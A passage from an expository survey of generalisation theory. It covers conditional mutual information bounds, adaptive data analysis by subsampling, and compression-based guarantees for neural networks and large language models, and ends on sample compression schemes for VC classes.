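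The next step turns the information into a gap. The ghosts are fresh records, so the expected gap equals the expected difference between the average loss on the ghosts and the average loss on the chosen records. If someone tossed the coins again after the mechanism had finished, the two records of each pair would be equally likely to play either role, and the expected difference would be zero. Only what the output reveals about the original coins can make it larger. Hoeffding's work on sums of independent numbers limits how far the n coins can push the difference, and a standard inequality converts information into a change in an expected value. Together they show that, for any t > 0 and losses between 0 and 1,

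$$\text{expected gap}\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{CMI}\,\ln 2}{t}+\frac{t}{2n}.$$

The best choice of t gives

$$\text{expected gap}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 2\;\mathrm{CMI}}{n}}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2k\ln(2n)}{n}},$$

where the second inequality is for compression schemes.

For a yes/no rule that always fits its sample, there is a better bound with a short proof. Suppose the rule errs on one record of a pair. That record must be the ghost, so the observer learns the coin with certainty, which is one full bit. The expected number of such pairs is n times the expected true error. The coins are independent, so the information about each of them adds up, and

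$$\text{expected true error}\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{CMI}}{n}.$$

The table applies both bounds to mechanisms from earlier sections, with n = 10,000.

| Mechanism | CMI in bits | Bound on expected gap, any later question | Bound on expected error of the rule | Actual expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random record | 1 | 0.012 | – | – |
| Cut-off at smallest yes | below 2 | 0.017 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
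| Rectangle | at most 53 | 0.085 | 0.0053 | at most 0.0004 |
| Memorising rule | about 5,100 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

The general formula allows the cut-off up to 14.3 bits, but Steinke and Zakynthinou show that it carries fewer than 2, because its position follows a simple pattern. The coins select the smallest yes measurement in the table with probability ½. If they don't, they select the next smallest with probability ½, or with certainty if the two belong to the same pair, and so on. The memorising rule reveals the coin of every pair with at least one no label, which is 51% of pairs.

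For the rectangle, counting alone gives a weaker guarantee here than it did in 1986. It bounds the expected error by 0.0053, while the realisable bound guarantees an error below 0.0037 for 95% of samples. However, CMI applies more widely. Steinke and Zakynthinou bound it for differentially private mechanisms and for every class of finite VC dimension d, where at least one method of minimising the sample error has a CMI of at most d ln n + 2 natural units. Other methods for the same class can have a much higher CMI, for instance if they encode the records in the last decimals of the rule. The gap bounds also extend to quantities that are not averages over single records, such as the probability that a random ill patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one.

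Like mutual information, CMI can be small even when a mechanism occasionally fails badly. A mechanism that publishes its whole sample with probability p, and otherwise nothing, has a CMI of about pn bits. No guarantee based on CMI alone can therefore have a confidence parameter δ below CMI/n, which is 0.005 for the rectangle. Steinke and Zakynthinou also bound the expected square of the gap, which limits the gap for a single sample. For any scheme with k = 1 and δ = 0.01, this gives a bound of 0.56, compared with 0.027 from the direct compression argument. CMI values add up for mechanisms chosen in advance, but they need not when the first output determines the second mechanism. For that case, Steinke and Zakynthinou define a stricter variant that takes the worst distribution over the coins.

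### Questions put to a random subsample

Random selection was nearly harmless in the examples of the previous sections, while the general bounds charged for the worst selection. Blanc built a method for adaptive analysis on this difference. The analyst chooses a function that takes w records and returns one of r possible answers. The mechanism draws w records at random from the sample, without replacement, applies the function and returns only the answer. The analyst sees it, chooses the next function, and so on for T rounds. The answers stay representative of the distribution, with high probability, if n is at least of order

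$$w\sqrt{T\,r}.$$

Using fresh records for each question would take wT records. Known lower bounds show that no method can improve on the square root of T.

The theorem rests on a bound on mutual information. If question t uses w_t records and has r_t possible answers, all the answers together reveal at most

$$\frac{4}{n}\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\,(r_t-1)\Big]$$

natural units of information about the sample, or 1.44 times as many bits. A yes/no question about one random patient out of 10,000 costs at most 0.00058 bits. The answer is a whole bit long, but nearly all of that bit reflects which patient the mechanism happened to draw. A million such questions cost at most 577 bits, which bounds the expected gap for the next question by 0.14. Counting the answers would give a million bits and a vacuous bound.

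To estimate an average, the clinic can ask many one-patient questions and count the votes. With 400 votes, an estimated proportion has a typical random error of 0.025 and costs at most 0.23 bits. After 100 questions the bound on the expected gap is 0.028, compared with 0.15 for exact proportions rounded to two decimals. Blanc proves that with about ln(T/δ)/τ² votes per question and a sample of order

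$$\frac{\sqrt{T\,\ln(T/\delta)\,\ln(1/\delta)}}{\tau^2},$$

every answer is within τ standard deviations of the truth, or within τ² if that is larger. A question to which 1% of patients answer yes therefore gets an answer about five times as precise as one that splits them evenly. Each answer also requires only a small part of the data.

Most earlier methods required working out how much noise to add to each answer. With subsampling, the random draw provides the noise. This also works when the answers are categories, where adding a random number makes no sense.

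Differential privacy cannot prove Blanc's theorem. Suppose exactly one of the n patients in the sample has a rare disease, and the analyst asks whether a randomly drawn patient has it. The answer is yes with probability 1/n, but it is never yes if that patient is removed from the sample. The privacy condition therefore holds only with an additive allowance of at least 1/n, which limits the analyst to about n questions. Blanc's theorem allows about n². The limits differ because differential privacy considers the removal of the worst possible record, whereas a record removed at random is the one that matters only once in n times.

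Blanc's proof, in the 2024 revision, removes a random half of the sample and compares the answers from the full sample with those from the remaining half. The expected divergence between them is at most 2w(r − 1)/n. Adding this up over adaptive steps is difficult because earlier answers make the sample elements depend on one another, the same problem that held back local statistical stability. Blanc therefore tracks how uncertain an observer who knows one random half of the sample remains about the other half. Each answer reduces this uncertainty by at most the divergence above, even if the elements have become dependent. Because the elements were independent at the start, the total information is at most twice the total reduction, which gives the factor of 4 in the bound. The 2023 version of the proof lost a factor of ln n unless the mechanism occasionally replaced an answer with a random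 one, so only the revision shows that the full result needs no extra noise.

The price of adaptivity is explicit. With probability 0.9, the probability of each possible answer to each question differs between the sample and the distribution by at most a constant times

$$\frac{w\sqrt{Tr}}{n}+\sqrt{\frac{w\ln(Tr)}{n}}.$$

Apart from its logarithm, the square-root term would appear even for a question fixed in advance. Adaptivity adds the other term, which is smaller as long as Tr is below about n/w. For one-patient yes/no questions on 10,000 records, ignoring constants, adaptivity adds little to the bound for the first 5,000 questions, and the bound becomes vacuous at around 50 million.

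A confidence of 0.9 is low, and mutual information cannot raise it much. For w = 1, Blanc avoids this limit by dividing the sample into groups. Drawing one patient from the whole sample is the same as choosing a group at random and then drawing a patient from it. Each group is unrepresentative with probability at most 0.1, say, and if the whole sample were badly unrepresentative, many groups would be too. Blanc shows that many groups are no more likely to be unrepresentative together than if they failed independently, so the failure probability shrinks exponentially with the number of groups. The proof fails for larger w, though Blanc conjectures that the result still holds. An analyst can avoid the problem by bundling the sample into blocks of w records and drawing one block at a time, but this reduces the effective sample size to n/w.

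### Accurate learners that must reveal their sample

CMI succeeds for cut-offs and rectangles but fails for *stochastic convex optimisation*, another large family of learning problems. Here the learner chooses a point θ, a list of D numbers, from a ball of fixed radius. Each record defines a loss that is a convex (bowl-shaped or flat) function of θ and changes at a limited rate. The learner wants the expected loss on a new record to be within ε of the best achievable. Good methods need on the order of 1/ε² records, however large D is.

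*Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) proved that accurate learning can require revealing information about the training records. It constructed a problem in which, for every learner that reaches accuracy ε, there is a distribution under which the learner's CMI is at least of order 1/ε². If the loss is also strongly convex, meaning that it has a minimum amount of curvature, the lower bound is of order 1/ε. Both bounds match the number of records that the best learners need. A learner that uses only that many records therefore reveals a constant fraction of the coins that selected them, and the CMI bound on its generalisation gap stays constant as n grows, although the true gap shrinks to zero. Bounds that measure the information about one record at a time fail in the same way.

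For example, suppose a clinic has records of a million yes/no genetic markers for each of 10,000 patients. The markers are independent fair coin flips, coded as +0.001 or −0.001 so that each record is a vector of length 1. The clinic publishes θ, the average of the records scaled up to length 1, and the loss of θ on a record z is −⟨θ, z⟩, the negative of their inner product. Before scaling, the average has an inner product of about 0.0001 with each record in the sample, because each record contributes one ten-thousandth of the average. For a new patient, the inner product is zero on average. The standard deviation is about 0.00001 in both cases, so anyone who has a patient's markers can tell whether that patient was in the sample. The CMI is therefore practically 10,000 bits, the maximum, yet the generalisation gap of θ is only about 0.01.

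With fair coins, this learner reveals more than it needs to, since every θ has the same expected loss and the clinic could return a fixed one. Attias and colleagues use distributions in which the markers are slightly biased in one direction or the other, so an accurate learner has to depend on the data. Their proof adapts *fingerprinting*, a technique for showing that accurate answers reveal who is in a data set. The proof requires D to be much larger than n, and it yields an adversary that identifies on the order of 1/ε² sample elements while rarely mistaking a new record for one of them.

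A scheme that keeps k elements has a CMI of at most k log₂(2n) bits, so an exact compression scheme for such a problem needs k to be at least of order

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\log_2(2n)}.$$

No scheme of constant size works at every accuracy, whereas four records are enough for a rectangle however small the permitted error. This limit is almost tight, because one can always keep about 1/ε² records at random and run a good learner on them alone. Compression can therefore reduce the data to roughly what the learner needed anyway, but hardly any further.

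### Measuring a simplified output

Even before the general theorem, *Sample-Conditioned Hypothesis Stability Sharpens Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Wang and Mao, 2023) dealt with an earlier convex counterexample of this kind by multiplying the information term by a measure of how much the loss changes when one element is replaced. The method requires a stable learner, for which this factor shrinks as the sample grows, so the bound shrinks too, even if the information does not.

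Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, need no such assumption. They measure the information in a simplified copy of the output θ. A random matrix, drawn independently of the data, projects θ from D dimensions to far fewer. They then coarsen the result, for instance by adding noise, and use the same matrix to map it back to D dimensions. The gap of the original θ is at most the CMI bound for the copy plus the average difference between the gaps of θ and the copy. The copy is used only in the proof, and the learner still outputs the full θ.

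For the problem of Attias and colleagues, a projection to a single number is enough. The loss is linear in θ, so the gap is linear too. Averaged over the random matrix and the noise, the mapped-back copy equals θ, and its average gap is therefore almost the same. But one noisy number reveals little about 10,000 coins. The resulting bound is

$$\text{expected gap}\;\le\;\frac{8LR}{\sqrt n},$$

where L limits how fast the loss changes and R is the radius of the ball. It holds for every learner, every distribution and every D. For the marker example it gives 0.08, where the original CMI bound is vacuous and the true gap is about 0.01.

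In the strongly convex version, the bound is again of order 1/√n. For a learner that reaches accuracy ε from about 1/ε records, the bound is of order √ε, which is larger than ε and so does not explain the learner's accuracy. Sefidgaran and colleagues obtain the slower rate n^(−1/4) for a wider family of problems, in which the loss depends on θ only through linear functions and need not be convex.

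They also argue that good generalisation does not require memorisation. For the linear problem, any learner has a compressed version with nearly the same expected gap. Any adversary that uses the compressed version's output to identify a constant fraction of the sample is at least as likely to accuse new records falsely. With 10,000 records, about 2,300 dimensions are enough to keep the difference between the gaps to order 1/√n. This does not contradict the theorem about adversaries, because that theorem assumes that θ has bounded length, and the compressed version's θ can be far longer than the original's.

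The projected bound also protects less than a small CMI would, because it covers only the loss of the published θ and not later questions about the same records. An analyst who sees the clinic's θ can ask what proportion of patients have an unusually large inner product with it. The proportion is nearly 100% in the sample and nearly zero among new patients, so the answer does not generalise and the CMI bound is correctly vacuous for this question.

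## Bounds for compressed neural networks, 2018 to 2026

Neural networks are hard to describe briefly because they usually have far more adjustable numbers, or *weights*, than training examples. Since 2018 researchers have looked for descriptions short enough to give useful bounds, first for image classifiers and then for language models.

### Counting raw bits

Take a network with one million weights that sorts images into ten classes. Each weight takes 32 bits, so the description length b is 32 million. Suppose the network labels all of its 50,000 training images correctly. With δ = 0.01, the Occam bound of 1987 limits its true error to

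$$\frac{32{,}000{,}000\,\ln 2+\ln 100}{50{,}000}\approx 444.$$

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound, which is more than 400, is vacuous. Hoeffding's version, which covers networks that make mistakes on the sample, adds 14.9 to the sample error. For the same network, the Occam bound would fall to 1 only with a sample of 22 million images. With the same 50,000 images, it falls below 1 if the description is shorter than about 72,000 bits, or 0.07 bits per weight, and reaches 10% at about 7,200 bits.

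Descriptions this short are possible because most of the 32 million bits hardly affect the predictions.

### Describing the weights

In 2018 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues measured how well a network's layers tolerate random noise. They showed that a tolerant network can be replaced by a simpler one that makes nearly the same predictions, and they bounded the simpler network's error. Their bounds were vacuous on MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and ImageNet (about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes).

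Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, instead ran ordinary compression software on trained networks and used the length of the result. They also exploited noise tolerance, through a *PAC-Bayes* bound. This type of bound covers a network that draws its weights at random from a distribution Q each time it makes a prediction. The analyst fixes another distribution P before seeing the data, and the description length becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P. In a standard form, with probability at least 1 − δ,

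$$\text{average true error}\;\le\;\text{average sample error}+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(n/\delta)+2}{2n-1}}.$$

If Q puts all its probability on one network, and P gives that network probability 2⁻ᵇ, the divergence is b ln 2, as in the Occam bound. If the network works equally well with noise in its weights, Q can spread over many similar networks. The divergence is then smaller, because the description doesn't have to specify one of them exactly.

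For MNIST, Zhou and his co-authors took a network with 431,000 weights, removed all but 1.5% of them and rounded the rest to a few shared values. The compressed network took 8.1 kilobytes, and noise tolerance reduced its effective size to 6.2 kilobytes. The resulting bound on the error was 46%, although networks of this kind misclassify only about 1% of new digits. For a network with almost no training errors, the bound they used is about 1 − e^(−K/n), where K is the effective size in nats and n is the number of training examples. With 60,000 training digits, this gives 45%, close to their figure.

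"Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale: A PAC-Bayesian Compression Approach" (2019) gave the first non-vacuous bound for ImageNet. A small network with two thirds of its weights removed had an effective size of 350 kilobytes. It mislabelled 40% of validation images, and the bound on its error rate was 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, built compression into the training. They write the D weights θ of a network as

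$$\theta=\theta_0+Pw,$$

where θ₀ is a random starting point, w is a list of d numbers with d far smaller than D, and P is a random matrix that turns w into D numbers. A random seed fixed in advance generates θ₀ and P, so the description needs only w. The training also chooses L values to which it rounds the entries of w, and a code gives the common values shorter names. If H is the average information per entry in bits, the description takes at most

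$$\lceil dH\rceil+L\,(16+\lceil\log_2 d\rceil)+2\ \text{bits}.$$

With d = 1,000 and L = 7, this is at most 2,992 bits, or 374 bytes. Their best MNIST bound was 11.6% at δ = 0.05, with a description of about this size, 0.38 kilobytes. The bound was 58.2% for CIFAR-10, which consists of small colour pictures in ten classes, and 93.5% for ImageNet. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet rather than from random weights lowered the CIFAR-10 bound to 35.1%, because the description then had to cover only the changes. An ordinary network mislabels about 6% of new CIFAR-10 pictures.

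### From documents to tokens

In all these cases a sample element is one labelled image, but the choice is less obvious for a language model. Such a model predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Its loss on a token is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to that token, so its average loss is measured in bits per token. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 15.6 bits per token.

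This loss has no upper limit, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, bound the loss by mixing the model's probabilities with a small share α of the uniform distribution over all V tokens. The loss on any token is then at most log₂(V/α) bits, which is 18.9 for α = 0.1. They treat each document as one data point, because tokens within a document depend on one another.

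One method combines the random matrix of 2022 with *low-rank adaptation*, which writes the change in each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For example, a 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, while two factors of rank 4 have 6,144 in total. With this method, a GPT-2 model of 124 million weights had a bound of 12.1 bits per token and a measured loss of 10.5 on validation text. The compression damages the model so much that it often writes ungrammatical sentences. A normally trained model of the same size had a measured loss of 4.35 but a vacuous bound of 70.8.

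Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, count tokens instead. Tokens are not independent, but for a fixed model the difference between the expected loss on the next token and the actual loss averages zero, whatever text came before. Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's to sums of such differences. With n tokens, a b-bit description and a loss range Δ, it gives

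$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb E\big[\text{loss on token }i\mid\text{text before it}\big]\;\le\;\text{measured loss}+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{b\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The sample is about a thousand times larger, so the description can be much longer and compression need not degrade the model as much. The table gives their bounds in bits per token, next to the document bound from 2023.

| Model | Compression | Sample element | Bound | Random guessing |
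|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | Random matrix and low rank | Document | 12.1 | 15.6 |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | Random matrix and low rank | Token | 10.5 | 15.6 |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | Rounding after training | Token | 7.6 | 15.6 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights | Rounding to 2 bits | Token | 4.3 | 15.0 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights | Rounding to 2 bits | Token | 6.4 | 15.0 |

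The LLaMA2 figures are based on 1.2 trillion tokens. With α = 0.1, two bits per weight add about 1.2 bits per token to the smaller model's bound and 3.6 to the larger model's, so the larger model has a worse bound even though it is the better model.

The token bound has a narrower scope than the document bound because it concerns text beginnings already in the sample, with only the next token newly drawn, and doesn't cover new documents. Lotfi and her co-authors reply that the next token is often hard to predict even from a known beginning, so a model cannot do well just by repeating what it saw. They also estimated the quantity that the bound limits for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with the models' average accuracy on other tasks. Because these models all come from one family, this is limited evidence about other kinds of text.

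### Describing the training run

Developers usually increase data and weights together. *Compute-optimal* training, which aims for the lowest loss from a given amount of computing, uses about 20 tokens per weight. If the number of bits per weight stays fixed, the network's description grows as fast as the data, so the bound's allowance for description length does not shrink with scale.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) derives a sharper token bound that takes account of how much the loss varies. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, give its main terms. For D training tokens and an L-bit description, let C be approximately L ln 2/D. Then, in natural units of 1.44 bits,

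$$\text{expected loss}\;\le\;\text{measured loss}+C\ln V+(\Sigma+\sqrt2)\sqrt C,$$

where Σ measures the variation of the loss. With 20 tokens per weight and 4 bits per weight, C is 0.139 and the allowance is at least 2.0 units for GPT-2's vocabulary. At 1 bit per weight it is at least 0.64. The normally trained GPT-2 model above had a measured loss of 3.0 in the same units, so the difference is substantial.

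Qiu and his co-authors reach about 1 bit per weight by describing how the model learned instead of its final weights. At each step, a student model proposes batches of text drawn from its own predictions, a stronger teacher model trained on real data picks one, and the student trains on it. The random proposals come from a shared seed, so the description needs only the index of each chosen batch. Anyone with the seed and these indices can regenerate the batches and repeat the training.

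Choosing between proposals takes roughly as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the teacher from the student. When the two agree, almost any proposal will do and the step takes almost no bits. *Prequential coding*, an older method, encodes the actual training text with the model's own predictions, so it needs bits for every unpredictable word, even after the model has stopped learning. For models of 100 million weights trained on 2 billion tokens, the new method used one to two orders of magnitude fewer bits per token.

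The number of bits per weight also falls as models grow, so the bound tightens with scale. It is tighter than the bound from rounding weights to 4 bits, even assuming that rounding does no harm. If the trend continued, the bound on the generalisation gap would shrink to zero. Qiu and his co-authors needed to compute only the length of the code, not produce it. Producing it requires a search for suitable proposals, which can take time exponential in the divergence.

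### Keeping a few training examples

A network can also be the output of a sample compression scheme. The reconstruction function is then a fixed training procedure, random seed included, and the k kept examples are the only data it receives. Dario Paccagnan, Marco Campi and Simone Garatti proposed a way to choose them, called *Pick-to-Learn*:

1. Start with an untrained network and an empty kept set.
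2. Among the examples outside the kept set, find the one on which the network does worst.
3. If the network's prediction on that example is good enough, stop. Otherwise add the example to the kept set, retrain on the kept set alone, and return to step 2.

Deleting an example that the method never picked doesn't change the worst example at any step or the stopping point. The kept set therefore stays the same, which is the preference property, so the 2023 bounds apply.

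Suppose the method keeps 500 of 50,000 images and the resulting network labels the other 49,500 correctly. With δ = 0.01, the 2023 bound on its true error is 1.2%, compared with 5.7% from the 1986 formula. If the analyst stops before the network labels all the other images correctly, the remaining mistakes count towards k. The method requires a great deal of retraining.

Networks usually train on *cross-entropy*, the same logarithmic loss that language models use, and a count of mistakes does not limit it. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, restate a bound that they proved in 2025 for losses with any values in a range of width λ. It holds for all kept sets at once, and needs no preference property:

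$$\text{true loss}\;\le\;\text{loss on the dropped examples}+\lambda\sqrt{\frac{1}{2(n-k)}\ln\frac{2\sqrt{n-k}}{P(k)\,\delta}},\qquad P(k)=\frac{6}{\pi^2(k+1)^2\binom nk}.$$

For the same 500 images, with cross-entropy capped at 9.21, the allowance is 1.55. This is large compared with the loss of 2.30 from guessing uniformly among ten classes, so the guarantee is weak. The allowance again includes the selection term, now multiplied by the wide range of the loss.

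### Describing a model to an informed reader

Researchers have compared thousands of published networks on the same test images and copied the designs that scored well, so the test set has influenced models that were never trained on it. The Ladder limits this influence by restricting what a leaderboard reveals, but it cannot be applied to a test set that is already public.

Arora and Yi Zhang proposed an estimate for this case in 2021, in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*. It is the number of bits needed to explain how to reproduce the model to an expert who fell asleep when the test set was created and has just woken up. The expert has the training data and can do the training, so the description needs only the recipe, such as the design of the network and the training schedule. Ideas that were common knowledge before the test set existed need no description, but residual connections, introduced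 in 2015, would need a full explanation if the test images date from 2012.

This description must contain everything the test set contributed to the model, so the 2015 description-length theorem applies. If 500 bits are enough and the test set has 50,000 images, the test error understates the true error by at most 0.06, with δ = 0.01. The bound does not depend on how many models other researchers tried. Its weak point is that the expert is imaginary, so the length of the description is a matter of judgement. Strictly, the bound applies to the model that the expert trains, which may have different random starting weights from the published one.

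In the experiments of Bertran and colleagues, a fresh AI agent takes the place of the expert, so each message has an actual reader. If each message has at most 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, counting all possible messages guarantees a gap of at most 0.20 for 5,000 validation examples at δ = 0.05. This bound is loose because the agents write in a dense technical shorthand that uses few of the possible messages. Bertran and colleagues suggest replacing the count with the probability that a language model gives to the message. At an average of 3 bits per token, the guaranteed gap would be at most 0.08. As with any other code, the analyst must choose the language model without using the validation data.

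### From the compressed network to the original

Most of these guarantees cover the compressed network, which may perform much worse than the one people use. The GPT-2 model that wrote ungrammatical text is an extreme case. Bounds for networks rounded after training are more relevant to practice, since people download and run the rounded LLaMA2 models. Qiu et al.'s bound covers the student, not the teacher, although they compare it with the test loss of normally trained models.

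Bazinet and his co-authors connect the two networks directly. If the original network mislabels an image, then either the compressed network, which they call a *surrogate*, mislabels it too, or the two give different answers. Hence

$$\text{true error of the original}\;\le\;\text{true error of the surrogate}+\Pr[\text{the two disagree}].$$

Any compression bound can limit the first term, the compressed network's error. Bounding the second term, the rate at which the compressed and original networks disagree, requires new images but no labels, because it only involves comparing the two networks' predictions. The exact binomial tail gives this bound from the number of disagreements observed. The original network can have any design, and its training does not have to change.

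They applied this to a network for MNIST with a measured error of 0.50% and one for CIFAR-10 with a measured error of 5.84%. The table gives the average bounds on the original networks' error at 99% confidence for each method of bounding the surrogate.

| Bound | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights, no surrogate | about 3 × 10⁸ % | about 4 × 10²¹ % |
| Partition of the image space, no surrogate | 86.6% | 90.6% |
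| Surrogate trained on a random subset | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Surrogate with compressed weights | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Surrogate with random weights (PAC-Bayes) | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Surrogate from Pick-to-Learn | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| Surrogate from the best other method of choosing examples | 21.5% | 81.7% |

The surrogate bounds are much tighter than the two that apply to the original network directly. But the tightest one comes from training on a random subset and testing on the rest, which needs no compression theory. If the images used to measure disagreement were labelled, the original network could be tested on them, and the exact binomial tail would give bounds of about 0.7% and 6.4% for these error rates. The method is therefore useful mainly when unlabelled data are plentiful and labels are scarce.

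It can also compare two networks that are both too large for a useful bound. For two language models that sort product reviews into positive and negative, the bound on the change in error from rounding the weights to 4 bits was about 2%.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the original model in a different way. It describes a simplified model by the P concepts that model uses from a pool of m, and adds the loss from the simplification to the bound. Choosing 1,000 concepts from 16,000 adds at most about 3,800 to the numerator under the square root, however many weights the model has. The theorem depends on assumptions about the pool, so it is less general than the disagreement bound.

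### A code chosen before the data

The analyst must fix the code before seeing the sample. Otherwise a code could give the trained network a one-bit name, and the bound would be tiny for any network. Small choices are easy to account for. If Lotfi and her co-authors try 1,000 combinations of settings, they can add ten bits to identify the one they used.

A more powerful remedy is to split the data. One part trains a starting network, and the other is used to compute the bound, which then needs a description of only the changes from that start. This lowered the 2022 bound for CIFAR-10 from 58.2% to 16.6%, and the one for ImageNet from 93.5% to 40.9%. But Lotfi and her co-authors found that the changes were close to nothing. The starting network had done the learning, and the second part of the data served as an ordinary test set. The compressed weights in Bazinet and his co-authors' table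 are similar. Their descriptions took 30 to 40 bytes, and on CIFAR-10 the changes barely improved the starting network. These guarantees are valid, but they provide little evidence that compression explains why the starting network works.

### Memorised labels

Networks can also fit randomly assigned labels. For 50,000 images in ten classes, nearly every random labelling takes about 166,000 bits to describe, more than twice the 72,000 at which the Occam bound becomes vacuous. No code can therefore give a useful bound for a network that has memorised such labels. The bound should be weak here, because the network's error on new random labels is 90%. Lotfi and her co-authors shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels and got a bound of 100% at every setting.

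Zhou and colleagues proved that the average information in a trained network is at least the number of training examples times a quantity that depends on how much the network overfits. In their experiments, even networks trained on fully random labels could lose half their weights without harm. When more weights were removed, the networks trained on more random labels lost training accuracy faster.

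A network that memorises some wrong labels and still predicts well is a harder case. Suppose 5,000 of the 50,000 labels are wrong, at random positions. Describing them takes about 39,300 bits, so the bound on the error of a network that fits them all is at least 54%, though its error on new labels from the same source could be close to 10%. Describing a simpler network that gets the 5,000 labels wrong, and counting them as mistakes, avoids those bits but again bounds a different network.

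Language models show a milder form of the same effect. Qiu and his co-authors trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The description-length term in their bound grew with each pass, and the bound was tightest after about one pass. However, their code length never decreases, so it also counts information that the model has since forgotten.

### Tight bounds and explanations

A bound can be close to the true error without explaining it. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, examined the 2022 method and found that the compressed network made many mistakes on the training data, while the original makes almost none. These mistakes accounted for most of the bound. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the divergence term barely changed as the sample grew. Zhang and Louis conclude that such a bound may reflect how well the network was compressed more than why the original works.

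Lotfi and colleagues had offered several comparisons as evidence for the explanation. Networks designed for images compress better than general ones on normal pictures, but lose this advantage when the pixels are shuffled. Ordinary training, which uses small random batches, gave nearly the same bounds as training on all the data at once (11.6% and 11.2% on MNIST), so the randomness does not seem essential. These comparisons support a link between structure in the data and short descriptions. But they concern the total bound, and Zhang and Louis object that its parts do not behave as the explanation requires.

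The newer code partly addresses this objection. In experiments by Qiu and his co-authors, models trained on random strings or endless repetition had short descriptions, models trained on images had longer ones, and models trained on text had the longest. The length therefore depends on how much there is to learn. Larger models also reached the same loss with shorter descriptions. The researchers acknowledge that part of this advantage comes from the extra computation larger models use in decoding, and they think it plausible that smaller models would compress further if larger ones helped encode their training data.

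## How small a compression scheme can be, 1986 to November 2026

Researchers found short descriptions of neural networks by experiment, one network at a time, but for classes of yes/no rules one can ask whether a short description must always exist. Littlestone and Warmuth proved in 1986 that a class with a small compression scheme is learnable. They left open whether every learnable class has a scheme whose size doesn't grow with the sample. A 2015 proof showed that every learnable class does, but nobody yet knows how small the scheme can be.

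### The VC dimension and the conjecture

Ignoring running time, a class of yes/no rules is learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. This is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, and for rectangles it is 4. If four patients are at the corners of a diamond, then for any subset of them, some rectangle contains that subset and leaves out the rest, which gives all 16 labellings. With five patients, no rectangle can label the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest yes and a remaining patient no, because any rectangle that contains those also contains everyone else.

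By the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma, a class of finite VC dimension d can label N points in at most (N + 1)ᵈ ways. For rectangles, where d = 4, this allows at most about 10⁸ of the roughly 10³⁰ possible labellings of 100 points.

Floyd and Warmuth conjectured that every class has a scheme of size O(d), meaning at most a constant times d. A weaker version of the conjecture is that every class has a scheme whose size is polynomial in d, such as d² or d³.

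A compression scheme cannot be much smaller than the VC dimension d. The lecture notes *Compression and VC-Dimension* show this by counting. If a class can label 100 points in every possible way, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ labellings, and a scheme without side information must map each one to a different kept set. There are only about 2.4 × 10²⁹ sets of up to 23 labelled points, so the scheme must keep at least 24. In general, a scheme without side information must keep at least d/5 points. Some classes need d points even with side information, such as the class of rules that label at most d whole numbers positive. This class produces on the order of nᵈ labellings of n numbers, but k kept points and a fixed number of bits can distinguish only on the order of nᵏ, so k must be at least d.

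According to Cai and colleagues, nobody knows of a class that needs more than d labelled elements. The corresponding conjecture for schemes that keep elements without their labels is false, because Pálvölgyi and Tardos found a class with d = 2 that needs three elements.

Two attempted proofs failed in 2022. In January, Zachary Chase submitted *Optimally compressing VC classes* (2022), which claimed a scheme of size d for every class of VC dimension d. Chase replaced the paper with an empty version a day later. In December, Mansouri and Zilles (2022) claimed a size of order d² in *A Labelled Sample Compression Scheme of Size at Most Quadratic*. They withdrew the paper after four days because the main claim was wrong.

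### A short list of rules that votes correctly

*Sample compression schemes for VC classes* (Moran and Yehudayoff, 2015; journal version 2016) gave the first scheme whose size depends only on d. The scheme's reconstruction function takes a majority vote of several rules from the class, each obtained from a few sample elements.

The proof starts from the fact that the class is learnable. For any weights on the elements of a sample that some rule in the class fits, a learning algorithm given a suitable set of O(d) elements returns a rule that is right on at least two thirds of the total weight. The rule may depend on the weights.

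The next step uses a game in which one player picks a sample element, the other picks a rule, and the second player wins if the rule labels the element correctly. For every random strategy of the first player, the second player has a rule that wins at least two thirds of the time. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the second player therefore has a single random strategy that wins at least two thirds of the time against every element.

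This strategy may spread over a huge number of rules, so the scheme needs a short list that approximates it. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each element shows that T rules drawn at random from the strategy can give a correct majority on all n elements if T is a little over 18 ln n. That is 166 rules for 10,000 elements, but the number grows with n, as it does for schemes based on boosting.

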